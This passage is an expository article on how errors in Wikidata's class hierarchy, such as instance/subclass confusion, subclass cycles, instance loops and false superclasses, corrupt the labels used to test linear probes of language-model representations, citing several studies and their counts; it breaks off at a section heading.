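# Errors in Wikidata's class hierarchy and their effect on tests of language-model representations

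## What are Wikidata's class links, and how do they become labels for a probe?

Wikidata is a free, general-purpose knowledge base that anyone can edit. Besides facts about particular people, places and things, it contains a class hierarchy, a network of links from things to the classes they belong to and from those classes to broader ones. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models can use these links to test whether a model's internal states reflect, for example, the fact that planets are astronomical objects. Such tests need a list of which concepts fall under which, and Wikidata contains a very large one. The list has errors, which can lower or raise a model's score.

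On 9 May 2026, for example, Wikidata placed the class film below the class condition. *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) traces this to a single link. Film falls under video work, which is sensible, but video work was linked up to video recording, which Wikidata describes as a technique, and further links led from there to condition. Every film in Wikidata was therefore classed as a condition. Suppose a researcher builds a test from that day's copy of Wikidata and uses a probe, a small function that reads an answer off the model's internal numbers, to check whether the model represents *Casablanca* as a condition. The probe returns no, but the answer in the key is yes, so the researcher records a mistake. This example is hypothetical, and Peng and colleagues ran no such test.

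### Items and the two links

Wikidata consists mostly of items. It had about 110 million in July 2024, according to *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024). Each item has an identifier, a label and a description. The identifier for the writer Douglas Adams, for example, is Q42. Editors add information as statements, each of which gives an item a value for some property. Two properties form the class hierarchy.

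*Instance of* (P31) links a thing to a class it belongs to. For example, Earth is an instance of terrestrial planet. *Subclass of* (P279) links a class to a broader class that contains all its members, so terrestrial planet is a subclass of planet. Dadalto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence of large-scale conceptual disarray in multi-level taxonomies in Wikidata* that "is a" can express both relations in English, as in "the Earth is a planet" and "a terrestrial planet is a planet", although only the first sentence is about a particular thing.

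If x is an instance of A, and A is a subclass of B, then x is also an instance of B. Wikidata's property page for *subclass of (P279)* gives this rule as "all instances of these items are instances of those items". For example, Douglas Adams is an instance of human, and human is a subclass of person, so he is also an instance of person. The rule applies again at every further subclass link, which is why *Casablanca* counts as an instance of condition.

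Patel-Schneider and Doğan note that Wikidata has no formal basis and does not formally define either property. The meaning of both depends on general agreement among editors, often recorded in item descriptions. Peng and colleagues also find no clear specification of the taxonomy. Classes are ordinary items, so the number of classes depends on how a class is defined. In June 2024, Patel-Schneider and Doğan counted 115,360 items that have an instance, about 4.2 million that have a subclass or a superclass, and about 17.7 million that are instances of the item called "class". About 19.3 million items met at least one of these three criteria. A researcher who wants to sample concepts from Wikidata at random must first choose a criterion, and the largest of the three populations is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest.

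### Collecting ancestors

Wikidata stores the links that editors enter and does not compute what follows from them. A link from Earth to terrestrial planet does not produce a further link from Earth to astronomical object. Users have to work out such consequences themselves, usually with a query in the language SPARQL. This one collects every class that Earth (Q2) belongs to:

```
SELECT ?class WHERE {
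  wd:Q2 wdt:P31/wdt:P279* ?class .
}
```

The middle part describes a path that begins with one instance-of link (P31). The slash means "followed by", and the asterisk means "any number of times, including none", so any number of subclass-of links (P279) can follow. The path ends at terrestrial planet if it has no subclass-of links, at planet if it has one, and so on up to "entity", the top class, which contains everything. The classes that the query returns are Earth's ancestors. If the starting point is itself a class, the path omits P31 and uses only P279.

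The query returns a set of classes but doesn't record how many links it takes to reach each one. A researcher can use the result to check whether Earth falls under "astronomical object", but must go back to the graph and count the links to find how far apart the two are.

### Class order

The path contains exactly one instance-of link because of the levels in the class hierarchy. A particular person or vessel is an individual. A *first-order class*, such as human or ship, has only individuals as instances. A *second-order class* has only first-order classes as instances. Patel-Schneider and Doğan give the example of watercraft type, whose instances are kinds of vessel, not individual vessels. Model series is a third-order class. A class's level is called its *class order*, and a class whose instances are themselves classes is a *metaclass*, so watercraft type is a metaclass and ship is not.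 A few very general classes, such as "entity", have instances at several levels and therefore no fixed order.

An instance-of link connects an item to a class one order higher. Dadalto and colleagues argue that a subclass-of link connects two classes of the same order, because the instances of a subclass are also instances of the broader class and so are one order below both.

Their example of a well-ordered chain is Cecil, a lion that a trophy hunter killed in Zimbabwe in 2015. Cecil is an instance of lion, lion is an instance of species, and species is an instance of taxonomic rank. All three links are correct, yet Cecil is not a species. Membership does not carry over from one instance-of link to the next, so a query that followed a second one would add false ancestors to the answer key. The same problem arises with Earth, which is a terrestrial planet. Terrestrial planet is a subclass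 of planet and also, correctly, an instance of astronomical object type, which is a metaclass. Earth is therefore a planet but not an astronomical object type.

### What a linear probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, represents every token as a long list of numbers called *activations*. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) examines four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Each list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and researchers can ask whether particular concepts correspond to particular directions in that space.

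The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formulates it this way: a concept has a direction φ such that the projection φ·h of an activation h onto φ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting φ changes the model's behaviour to match. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak version only some. There are good counterexamples to the strong version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which days of the week lie on a circle. It also criticises the weak version as hard to falsify, since a failure for one concept leaves all the others open. For hierarchies, the corresponding claim is that directions, subspaces or linear maps in the activations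 reflect which concepts fall under which.

Researchers usually test such claims with a *linear probe*. For a yes-or-no question, the probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. A positive result means yes. The researcher collects activations for many examples that have recorded answers, or labels, and an algorithm chooses the w and b that best reproduce those labels. The researcher then scores the probe on examples that were not used in training. Labels are therefore used both to train the probe and to score it.

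According to Barez and colleagues, high accuracy is evidence that the activations contain the information in a form that a linear function can read, but it leaves open whether the model uses it. They give two possible reasons for low accuracy, that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it. A third possible reason is that the probe read the activations correctly but the label was false.

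Correct labels can still produce a misleading probe result if they describe the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues report an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like evidence against a linear representation of the board. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at the model's fourth layer, although the model was the same and both sets of labels were correct. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a specific model, location in the model, definition of the feature and evaluation dataset. A study that takes its labels from Wikidata relies on Wikidata's editors for the definition and much of the dataset.

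### Five labels from one graph

The same graph can supply several labels. For example, Earth links up to terrestrial planet, which links to planet, which links to astronomical object. Star is another subclass of astronomical object. For simplicity, this example assumes that each of these has a single upward link and that astronomical object is k links below "entity".

| Label | Question | Answers on the chain |
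|---|---|---|
| Direct parent | Which class is one link above? | Earth: terrestrial planet. Terrestrial planet: planet. |
| Ancestor membership | Does this item fall under that class? | Earth under astronomical object: yes. Earth under star: no. |
| Depth | How many links separate the class from "entity"? | Planet: k + 1. Terrestrial planet: k + 2. |
| Distance | How many links lie on the shortest path between two classes? | Terrestrial planet to astronomical object: 2. Terrestrial planet to star: 3. |
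| Relative generality | Which of two classes contains the other? | Planet contains terrestrial planet. Planet and star: neither. |

Sakata and colleagues use the direct parent. Their correct answers form chains, such as Cairo, Egypt, Northern Africa, Africa, and they use only hierarchies in which every node has one parent. Wikidata allows more than one. *Instances and Classes*, a tutorial on querying Wikidata, gives the example of the Star Wars film *The Last Jedi*, which is an instance of both film and 3D film. If a researcher keeps only one of these as the correct answer, a probe that returns the other is marked wrong even though its answer is true.

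The tutorial also says that editors should set instance of to the most general sensible value and put the detail elsewhere. George Lucas, for example, is an instance of human, and "film director" goes under the occupation property. Under that convention nearly everybody's direct parent is human, so the class links would not include the step from Babe Ruth to baseball player, which is the kind of relation Sakata and colleagues want to study. This is not an error in Wikidata, but a researcher who takes direct parents from P31 will get a very flat hierarchy of persons.

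Ancestor membership is more forgiving, since any true ancestor counts as correct. Its negative answers are less reliable than its positive ones, because they rest on the absence of a path rather than on a path that someone entered. Patel-Schneider and Doğan stress that Wikidata is incomplete by design, so a link may be missing only because nobody has added it yet.

Depth and distance are numbers, so a probe for them has to predict a quantity. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trains linear probes for both, mainly on small binary trees whose nodes carry random numbers. A full binary tree two levels deep has seven nodes, one root and exactly one route between any two nodes, so each label has one correct value. Wikidata is not a tree. In May 2026, film stood under visual work, audiovisual work and video work, among others, and a class with several routes to "entity" has several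 candidate depths. The researcher must use the shortest route, the longest or some average, and the label depends on that choice. A smaller choice is whether to count the instance-of link, which would put Earth at k + 3.

Relative generality requires the least information, only the direction of a path between two classes. It is undefined for classes on separate branches, such as planet and star, but it is robust to editing. If someone inserts a new class between terrestrial planet and planet, the direct parent of terrestrial planet changes, and its depth and its distance from planet each grow by one, even though nothing about planets has changed. Ancestor membership and relative generality stay the same for the existing classes.

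The false link from video work to video recording gives one class, video work, a wrong direct parent. Ancestor-membership labels then wrongly place video work and everything beneath it, including *Casablanca*, under each unrelated class that they reach only through this link. The link also makes the class "condition" more general than film. It may also change film's depth, depending on whether the new route is shorter or longer than the existing ones and which route the researcher counts.

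Sakata and colleagues avoided the problem by having the language model GPT-5 propose candidates for their hierarchies of persons and organizations, and they used Wikidata only to confirm that each entry existed. They did this because knowledge bases sometimes contain category names that exist for taxonomic convenience and that people seldom use. *Enriching Taxonomies Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes Taxoria, a tool that asks a language model to extend an existing taxonomy with new subclasses. Below a certain level, the model began to produce instances instead of subclasses. The developers tried to ground the output using Wikidata's instance-of links, but found inconsistencies and wrong types there too.

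## How often does Wikidata confuse classes with their instances?

Wikidata's editors often use *instance of* where they should use *subclass of*, or the reverse, but nobody has measured how often. Researchers have instead counted items whose links conflict with one another. Their results range from about one class in twenty to nearly every class, partly because they counted different things and partly because some of the links that break their rules are correct.

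Editors' corrections give some evidence of the confusion. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) examines statements that editors had removed, and reports nearly half a million cases in which "subclass of" replaced "instance of" or the reverse. In about 44,000 of them, "subclass of" replaced "instance of". For example, editors changed laboratory centrifuge from an instance of laboratory equipment to a subclass of it, and Chemical Markup Language from a subclass of markup language to an instance of it. Both changes look right. These figures cover only the links that somebody noticed.

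### Three conflicting patterns

Only instance-of links lead to a higher class order. So if every class has a fixed order, some combinations of links are contradictory because they put one item at two orders at once. In *Applying a Multi-Level Modeling Theory to Assess Taxonomic Hierarchies in Wikidata* (2016), Brasileiro, Almeida and colleagues searched a January 2016 dump (a downloadable copy of the database) for three such combinations.

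The most common error was a double link, in which an item is an instance of a class and also a subclass of it, either directly or through other classes. Earthquake, for example, was both an instance and a subclass of natural disaster. The subclass link makes it a kind of disaster, with members such as the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, while the instance link would make it a single disaster, which could have a date. Brasileiro and colleagues think the instance-of link is the mistake.

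Mixed parents occur when a class has two direct parents and one of them is an instance of the other. For example, Wikidata listed crawler excavator as a subclass of both excavator and heavy equipment, and excavator as an instance of heavy equipment. This implies that both a particular crawler excavator and the class excavator are pieces of heavy equipment, even though the class is a category of machines.

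A skipped level occurs when an item is an instance of two classes, one of which is itself an instance of the other. Central Park was an instance of both "urban park" and "park", while "urban park" was an instance of "park". These links make the class "urban park" an individual park, like Central Park. Making "urban park" a subclass of "park" instead would remove the conflict.

| Pattern | Occurrences | Items involved | Share |
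|---|---|---|---|
| Double link | 14,320 | 15,177 | 85% of 17,819 classes |
| Mixed parents | 257 | 441 | 2.5% of 17,819 classes |
| Skipped level | 6,708 | 7,082 | 0.1% of 6,963,059 items |

The 2016 result is often quoted as a single figure. *Evidence of large-scale conceptual disarray in multi-level taxonomies in Wikidata*, a follow-up from the same research group, gives it as 87.5% of 17,819 classes. The 2016 paper does not include that number, which is the sum of its figures for two patterns, 85% and 2.5%. The sum is correct only if no class was involved in both patterns. If every class in the 2.5% was also in the 85%, the total would be 85%.

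The 17,819 classes are also a small and unusual group, drawn from hierarchies with more than one level of classification, where these conflicts can arise. Wikidata's subclass-of hierarchy had 337,102 classes at the time, and the 15,177 with a double link were 4.5% of these. It isn't quite clear how Brasileiro and colleagues chose the 17,819, because they describe them first as classes that have instances and then as classes that are themselves instances, which are different conditions.

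### Two million cases, mostly genes and proteins

*Type or Individual?* (Dadalto, Almeida and colleagues, 2021) repeated the search for double links, and their longer 2024 paper added mixed parents. Both papers use a September 2020 dump, filtered to the 2,452,006 items with a subclass-of link. They found 2,035,434 double links, each a pair of one item and one class. The comparable count for January 2016 was 14,320, so the number of double links had grown about 140-fold while the number of classes had grown roughly sevenfold.

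The subclass-of link is direct in 1,279,629 of these pairs. In the remaining 37%, at least one other class lies between the two, so an editor looking only at the item's own page would not see the conflict.

Mixed parents seem to have increased even more, from 257 to 3,006,945, but that comparison is misleading. The 2016 search covered direct links only, whereas the later one followed chains of up to eight links. With direct links only, Dadalto and colleagues found 646 cases. On a like-for-like basis this pattern grew more slowly than Wikidata's classes did. (Patel-Schneider and Doğan cite the later count as over 3,022,698, which is actually the number of direct subclass-of links in the dump.)

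Most of the double links are in biology. Gene accounts for 971,982 pairs and protein for 757,360, together 85% of the total. Position, in the sense of a role in an organisation, comes third with 103,545. The share of a class's instances that are also its subclasses varies widely. It is 96.8% for gene, 61.1% for language, 23.3% for award and 0.1% for chemical compound. The two-million total therefore gives little idea of the rate in a test set about awards, for example.

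### Classes with more than one order

Patel-Schneider and Doğan took a different approach and tried to compute the order of every class. Wikidata has an item called "first-order class", another called "second-order class", and so on up to the fifth. Starting from these, Patel-Schneider and Doğan applied two rules:

- An instance of a class of order n + 1 has order n.
- A subclass of a class of order n also has order n.

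In the dump of 18 June 2024, the rules classified 3,238 classes as third-order, 2,447,483 as second-order and 14,062,244 as first-order. A class that has instances cannot have two fixed orders, yet the rules also classified 2,386,595 of the second-order classes as first-order. That is 97.5% of them, or 98% of the 2,435,283 total that the paper gives elsewhere. The rules also classified 3,159 of the 3,238 third-order classes as second-order.

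These numbers are a poor guide to how many separate mistakes Wikidata contains. Under both rules, subclasses inherit an order from the classes above them, so one wrong link near the top can give every class beneath it a second, conflicting order. For example, Patel-Schneider and Doğan found that "group or class of chemical entities", a third-order class, had a second-order parent. All of its more than 3,000 subclasses inherited the conflict.

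In July 2024 they removed that link, repaired several others, and reran the queries. The number of third-order classes that were also second-order rose from 3,159 to 3,446, although they had expected a large drop. Many of the classes had a second source of conflict, which the repairs had left in place. Protein family, for example, was second-order by one route and third-order by another, through "group or class of proteins".

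This explains why the conflicts remained, but it explains less well why they increased. The number of third-order classes had grown from 3,238 to 3,565, so the share in conflict fell slightly, from 97.6% to 96.7%. The second dump also contained about six weeks of edits by other people, and Patel-Schneider and Doğan warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

They also counted what they call *split-order classes*. A class S is split-order if some item is both a subclass of S and a subclass of an instance of S. Either subclass-of path can have any length, including zero, so the definition covers both double links and mixed parents. For example, personalization was a subclass of knowledge system and also an instance of specialty, another subclass of knowledge system. That puts personalization both at the same order as knowledge system and one order below it.

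The search returned 84,158,269 pairs of an item and a class, but only 6,379 distinct split-order classes. Nearly half of these, 3,037, were split by a single item, and 5,346 by ten or fewer. Every split-order class has at least one instance, and together they make up 5.5% of the 115,360 items that have instances. They include prominent classes such as human and ship. One cause is instance loops, in which an item is recorded as an instance of itself.

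The two results are compatible because the 5.5% figure covers classes with a conflict somewhere below them, while the 97.5% figure covers classes with one somewhere above them. A few badly placed classes with millions of descendants can produce both figures.

### A stricter rule

Zhao and Takeda (2025) report the highest rates in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*. They chose six subject areas and drew five random samples of 100 entities from each. They examined the instance-of and subclass-of links around each entity and flagged the entity if those links departed from a reference pattern. In most areas they flagged at least 40% of the entities, and in some, such as genetics and geography, between 80% and nearly 100%. They used a 2024 Wikidata dump, though the paper gives the month as July in one place and October in another.

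These rates of rule-breaking come from six chosen subjects and can't be extended to Wikidata as a whole. The rule is also very strict. It allows a class to be an instance of an abstract item such as "class", but not of anything with what Zhao and Takeda call "actual meaning". Taken literally, it would flag terrestrial planet for being an instance of astronomical object type, although that link is correct and useful.

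Zhao and Takeda then searched the whole dump for "clean" classes, which have exactly one subclass-of link, no instance-of link to a real-world class, and at least one instance. Only 43,065 of about 4.9 million classes qualified, and their instances made up 9.2% of all entities. The test also excludes classes that correctly have two parents.

Zhao and Takeda write that this result does not mean only a tenth of Wikidata is reliable, since the filter counts every extra link as an error regardless of its meaning. Some redundant links may be useful, for instance as shortcuts in question answering. They call it "theoretically unfounded" to label every flagged entity as wrong, and propose a graded risk score. They leave a detailed manual check of the flagged entities to future work.

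### How many of the conflicts are errors?

Wikidata correctly lists "company" as both an instance of "type of organisation" and a subclass of "organization". "Type of organisation" is a metaclass, so its instances are kinds of organisation, such as "company". A particular firm is an instance of "company" and therefore an organization, but it is not a type of organisation. Peng, Bonald and Alam (2024) discuss this example in *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* and accordingly treat "company" as a class.

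By contrast, they count hydrogen as an instance and not a class. Wikidata makes it an instance of chemical element and a subclass of energetic material. But these two links are as consistent as company's, provided that chemical element is a metaclass. Hydrogen is then a first-order class whose members are particular portions of hydrogen. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) reports that Wikidata does mark chemical element as second-order. A guide from Blue Obelisk, a group that promotes open data in chemistry, describes a similar convention for chemicals, in which each is an instance of "type of chemical entity" or another metaclass.

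Chemical element was also incorrectly classified as a subclass of concrete object, which is a first-order class. This made hydrogen a concrete object, when it should be a class of concrete objects. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* recommends removing chemical element from the subclasses of concrete object. Hydrogen's own links could stay as they are.

Wikidata makes scientist both an instance of profession and a subclass of person. Peng, Bonald and Alam cite this as an example of confusion between instances and classes, as does *YAGO 4.5* (Suchanek, Alam and colleagues, 2023), which describes a cleaned knowledge base built from Wikidata. But the 2020 dump marked profession as a second-order class, meaning that its instances are themselves classes, and on that reading the two links are consistent. An error arises when a class is both an instance of profession and, directly or indirectly,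 a subclass of it. In the 2016 dump, computer scientist was both an instance and an indirect subclass of profession, and Tim Berners-Lee was an instance of computer scientist, which implied that Berners-Lee was a profession.

By convention, Wikidata makes people instances of human and stores their occupations separately, which avoids that result. But it still has classes such as plumber, and it has no way to infer that a human whose occupation is plumber belongs to that class (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2025, *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design*).

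Wikidata's classification of genes contains an actual conflict. The item TP53, a human gene, is an instance of gene and also a subclass of protein-coding gene, which is a subclass of gene. Dadalto and colleagues argue that TP53 is a first-order class whose members are the physical copies in people's cells, and that gene is a second-order class. On this view, TP53 should be an instance of protein-coding gene, not a subclass of it. They suggest that no one has noticed any absurd consequences because Wikidata doesn't record individual copies of a gene.

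The same pattern does more harm when editors have recorded other items below the doubly linked one. Mayor is an instance of position and also, through public office, a subclass of it. Frank Hilker is an instance of mayor, so following the subclass links classifies him as a position, which is false. For TP53, by contrast, the label "falls under gene" is true whichever link one follows. The number of double links is therefore a poor guide to the number of false ancestor labels, especially as most double links involve genes and proteins.

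Some conflicts have no obvious solution. Death is an instance of biological process, and the death of James Dean is an instance of death, which suggests that biological process is second-order. But biological process is also a subclass of occurrence, whose instances are single events with dates, which suggests that it is first-order. French can mean one language or a class of varieties that includes Quebec French, so Dadalto and colleagues would split the item in two.

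In Wikidata, a class that rightly has no fixed order, such as "entity", is called a *variable-order class*. Dadalto and colleagues left classes marked this way out of their rankings. Patel-Schneider and Doğan count some, such as "entity" and "class", among their 6,379 split-order classes, although they think most classes should have a fixed order.

Researchers disagree about what Wikidata is for, which affects whether they see these cases as errors. Dadalto and colleagues hold it to the standard of a logical classification, in which contradictory links are mistakes, though they also cite Voß, who considers Wikidata "more a thesaurus than a classification". Doğan and Patel-Schneider say that Wikidata deliberately defines classes loosely, so any useful concept can be one, even "former fan of ABBA". This definition allows unusual classes, but it does not make it true that Frank Hilker is a position.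 False statements like this are the strongest evidence of error, but none of these studies estimates how many of the flagged links produce one.

### Where the conflicts come from

Dadalto and colleagues attribute the confusion partly to language. Besides the two meanings of "is a", they point to words that can refer to a thing and its type at once. In "these ducks in the backyard are common around Europe", "these ducks" refers both to the particular birds in the backyard and to the kind of bird that is common around Europe. Editors without training in modelling may carry this ambiguity into the links.

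Edits that each look reasonable can also conflict with one another. The language Guarani was at first only an instance of language. A later edit made it a subclass of "indigenous language of the Americas", which is an indirect subclass of language, so Guarani became both an instance and an indirect subclass of language. Wikidata's constraint reports could have caught this combination, but when Dadalto and colleagues examined them, the reports checked only five classes for it, such as musical instrument, and ignored indirect links.

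Bulk imports are the most likely explanation for the number of cases. Editors and automated programs copy records from biological databases such as UniProt and NCBI Gene, often without deciding whether a record describes a class or an individual. A single poor template can produce hundreds of thousands of double links. The dominance of gene and protein fits this explanation, although Dadalto and colleagues did not count double links by source. *OntoKG* (2026), which builds a knowledge graph from the January 2026 dump, filters out records from 19 known import databases and describes automated imports and infrastructure entries as a substantial share of Wikidata.

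Declaring the order of a class has not prevented conflicts. In 770,638 of the double links from 2020, the upper class had a declared order. The class "protein", which is marked as second-order, could alone account for about 98% of these.

### One dump, different labels

Anyone extracting a hierarchy from Wikidata has to decide how to treat items that have both "instance of" and "subclass of" links. Peng, Bonald and Alam give "instance of" priority unless the item's parent is a metaclass. They count a parent as a metaclass if it is an instance of "metaclass" or "second-order class" and its label contains a word such as "type", "class", "genre" or "profession". They exclude labels that contain a preposition, but taken literally this rule would also exclude "type of organisation", so their actual procedure is presumably looser.

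The rule treats company and hydrogen differently because "type of organisation" contains one of the keywords and "chemical element" does not, although Wikidata marks chemical element as second-order. Applied to the March 2024 dump, the rule left about 1.7 million classes, compared with 4.1 million in Wikidata's own taxonomy.

For YAGO 4.5, Suchanek and colleagues start from the opposite rule and treat any item with a subclass-of link as a class. For example, English is an instance of natural language and a subclass of Anglic, and it becomes a class because it has subclasses, such as American English. They make an exception for commercial products, which they identify by the manufacturer property and turn into instances. Otherwise, recording that a product line had won an award would imply something about every unit.

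The table applies the two basic rules to the examples in this section. Both projects later filter their hierarchies, so the final versions may not include some of these items.

| Item | Status and direct parent, Peng, Bonald and Alam | Status and direct parent, Suchanek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Company | class, under organization | class, under organization |
| Scientist | class, under person | class, under person |
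| Hydrogen | instance, under chemical element | class, under energetic material |
| TP53 | instance, under gene | class, under protein-coding gene |
| English | instance, under natural language | class, under Anglic |

A third option is to follow both instance-of and subclass-of links, as *Automatic Bottom-Up Taxonomy Construction* (2024) does to build a taxonomy of software topics. Machine learning then has both computer science and academic discipline as parents, although computer science is a broader field and academic discipline is a type of field.

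Newer work has not settled how to treat metaclasses. In 2026 Peng and colleagues still listed better handling of them as future work for WiCleanData. Two studies could therefore use the same Wikidata dump to test a probe on hydrogen's direct parent, with one counting "chemical element" as correct and the other "energetic material".

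## How common are cycles and false superclasses, and how far do they spread?

Even when editors choose the right kind of link, they can attach it to the wrong class. Occasionally the links then form a circle, but far more often they lead up to a class that does not contain the item (a false superclass). Researchers have found only a few dozen circles of subclass-of links, whereas more than two million items have at least one false superclass.

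### Subclass cycles

A subclass cycle is a chain of subclass-of links that returns to its starting point. In March 2024, Wikidata listed axiom as a subclass of first principle, first principle as a subclass of principle, and principle as a subclass of axiom. Since a subclass of a subclass is also a subclass, each class contains the other two, so all three must have the same members. The first two links are plausible, but the third implies that every principle is an axiom.

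In the 2024 paper that gives this example, Peng and colleagues report 35 cycles in the dump of 22 March 2024. In the WiCleanData paper, they report 36 "taxonomic loops" in the data of 9 May 2026. Neither paper explains its count. Both describe a search that starts at "entity", works down through the subclasses and breaks any link that would close a cycle, so the figures may be numbers of broken links, though this is only a guess. The number of broken links can differ from the number of cycles.

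If an editor also made principle a subclass of first principle, the hierarchy would contain two cycles, one with three classes and one with two. A search that started at principle would break two links, but a search that started at first principle could remove both cycles by breaking a single link. Counting groups of entangled classes would also give a total of one.

Suchanek and colleagues found 47 pairs of classes that were subclasses of each other, such as method and technique, and 15 cycles of three or more classes. Their total of 62 is well above 35, but the difference could come from different dumps, different counting rules or both. For the same reason, the increase from 35 to 36 doesn't show whether cycles are becoming more common.

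Cycles are rare by any of these counts, since Wikidata had about 4.1 million classes and 4.8 million subclass-of links in March 2024. Doğan and Patel-Schneider also describe the number of cycles as small, and say that editors rightly treat them as errors. A search that starts at "entity" would miss any cycle with no path to "entity", but only 28,648 classes, or 0.7% of the total, lacked such a path in July 2025.

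A cycle can still affect many classes outside it. For example, everything below principle also falls under axiom, including kinds of principle unrelated to axioms. None of these papers reports how many classes lie below the cycles.

### Instance loops

In the June 2024 dump, Patel-Schneider and Doğan found 120 items that were instances of themselves. Seven were correct, all of them very general classes such as "entity", which is itself an entity. The other 113 were mistakes, including Romani cuisine, the Didachara mosque and "Water scarcity in Nigeria". In 86 of these cases, a single instance-of link connected the item to itself. The remaining loops ran through other items.

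The 113 mistakes left 1,171 classes without a fixed order. Human was one of them, because Wikidata recorded several people as instances of themselves. Anything with an instance is a class, so each of these people counts as a class, and human, which has them as instances, must be at least second-order. But each person's only recorded instance is that same person, now counted as a class, so the person must be at least second-order too. Human must then be at least third-order, and the same reasoning can be repeated forever.

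Patel-Schneider and Doğan measured this effect with a *minimum order*, the lowest order that the chain of instances below a class allows. They doubt that any Wikidata class should be above third-order, except for a few special classes that exist to define the orders. Yet they found 1,413 classes with a minimum order of six or more, including all 1,171 classes above the faulty loops (83% of the total).

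On 19 July 2024 they broke all 113 loops by removing a link from each. In a dump from the end of that month, the number of classes with a minimum order of six or more had fallen to 722, but it would have been 242 if all 1,171 had dropped out. Many stayed because the first search had missed loops with two instance-of links. For example, legal abuse was an instance of abuse of rights, which was an instance of legal abuse.

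Some of the remaining chains involved no loop. Wikidata listed Bennifer, a nickname for a celebrity couple, as an instance of Jennifer Lopez, which made Lopez a class. It had 591 such direct instances of individual humans, 538 of them because the class Ogham Person Concept had mistakenly been made an instance of human. Patel-Schneider and Doğan repaired these cases and the two-link loops on 29 July. The second dump has the same date, so the figure of 722 probably does not reflect those repairs, though it does reflect any changes other editors had made since June.

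Instance loops damage ancestor labels much less than they damage class order. The usual query follows only one instance-of link, so a mosque recorded as an instance of itself becomes its own ancestor. The error spreads to another item only if that item is an instance or subclass of the mosque.

### From city to mathematical object

In March 2024, Wikidata classed every city as a mathematical object. Peng and colleagues trace the error through three links:

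| Link | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| City is a subclass of spatial entity | Yes. A city occupies space. |
| Spatial entity is a subclass of geometric object | No. A city has a shape, but it is not a shape. |
| Geometric object is a subclass of mathematical object | Yes. |

The published version of the paper includes a diagram of the 20 classes above "city or town", among them both "artificial object" and "abstract entity". When Peng and colleagues cut the false link above "spatial entity", two false ancestors, "mathematical object" and "abstract entity", disappeared from the diagram.

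In May 2026, the chain from film to condition had the same structure. Its false link made video work a subclass of the technique of video recording, but a film is a product of that technique, not a kind of technique.

A chain of subclass-of links can lead to a false superclass even when every link looks right. In Wikidata, book reasonably falls under communications media but, further up, wrongly falls under state. Peng and colleagues cite this as a limitation of their method, which checks one link at a time. A chain of true subclass-of links cannot lead to a false conclusion, so some class in such a chain must mean one thing to the editor who linked it to its subclass and another to the editor who linked it to its superclass.

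### How one link affects everything below it

A false link from a lower class to an upper class creates false ancestor labels in three steps:

1. The lower class gains the upper class as a direct parent.
2. It also gains every ancestor of the upper class.
3. Every subclass and instance below the lower class gains all of these ancestors too.

The number of false labels is therefore roughly the number of items at or below the lower class, multiplied by the number of false ancestors that the link adds. Suppose that video work and its subclasses come to 100 classes, with 50,000 individual works among their instances, and that the link to video recording adds three false ancestors. The result is 50,100 × 3 = 150,300 false ancestor labels, but only one false direct parent. If an editor made the same mistake on a class with ten instances and no subclasses, there would be 11 × 3 = 33 false ancestor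 labels. (The numbers are invented.)

The error remains even when other links are correct. Film also reaches "entity" through "visual work", but the ancestor query collects classes from every path, so "condition" stays on the list. Most items have many paths to "entity". Peng and colleagues put the average at 37 in 2024 and 75 in 2026, and a false link on any one path is enough to add a false ancestor.

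In *Wikidata as a Challenge for Rule Systems*, Patel-Schneider and Doğan report that Wikidata's links implied about 125 million subclass relations and 1.5 billion instance relations in September 2025. That is about 26 subclass relations for each of the 4.8 million subclass-of links that editors had entered as of March 2024. They write that most statements in Wikidata are correct, but that even a low percentage of incorrect ones can lead to many incorrect inferences.

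### Classes that should not overlap

No one has checked all these relations by hand, but some errors show up as contradictions. Two classes are *disjoint* if nothing can belong to both, as with abstract entities and concrete objects. If Wikidata places a class under both, at least one of the two ancestor labels must be false.

For *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider searched for such contradictions in July and August 2024. They began with 758 statements in which editors had divided a class into non-overlapping parts. These gave 7,027 pairs of disjoint classes. For each pair, they counted the classes that fell under both (subclass violations) and the items that were instances of both (instance violations).

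Only 51 pairs had any subclass violations, but the totals were large:

| | Subclass violations | Instance violations |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 86,042 | 9,951,333 |
| "Abstract entity" and "concrete object" | 47,623 | 2,203,817 |
| Share due to that pair | 55% | 22% |

The totals add up the results for each pair, so they count an item once for each pair it violates. "Turkmen tribes", for example, fell under both abstract entity and concrete object, and under both person and organization. The 2025 paper by Patel-Schneider and Doğan describes these totals as 86,000 classes and nearly 10 million entities, but the numbers of distinct classes and entities must be lower.

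The figures for a single pair don't have this problem. About 2.2 million items, roughly 2% of the 113 million in Wikidata at the time, were instances of both abstract entity and concrete object, so each had at least one false ancestor. The 47,623 classes under both made up about 1.2% of all classes under either.

The study both overcounts and undercounts false ancestors. Some violations don't involve a false ancestor. For example, editors had divided vehicle into four disjoint classes (land vehicle, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft), although a seaplane is both a watercraft and an aircraft. A class that cannot have any members, such as "abnormal number", can also fall under two disjoint classes without either ancestor being false. The search also finds a false ancestor only if editors have declared it disjoint from one of the item's other ancestors. Editors have declared just 7,027 disjoint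 pairs among millions of classes, so the search probably misses a great many false ancestors.

### A few links cause most of the contradictions

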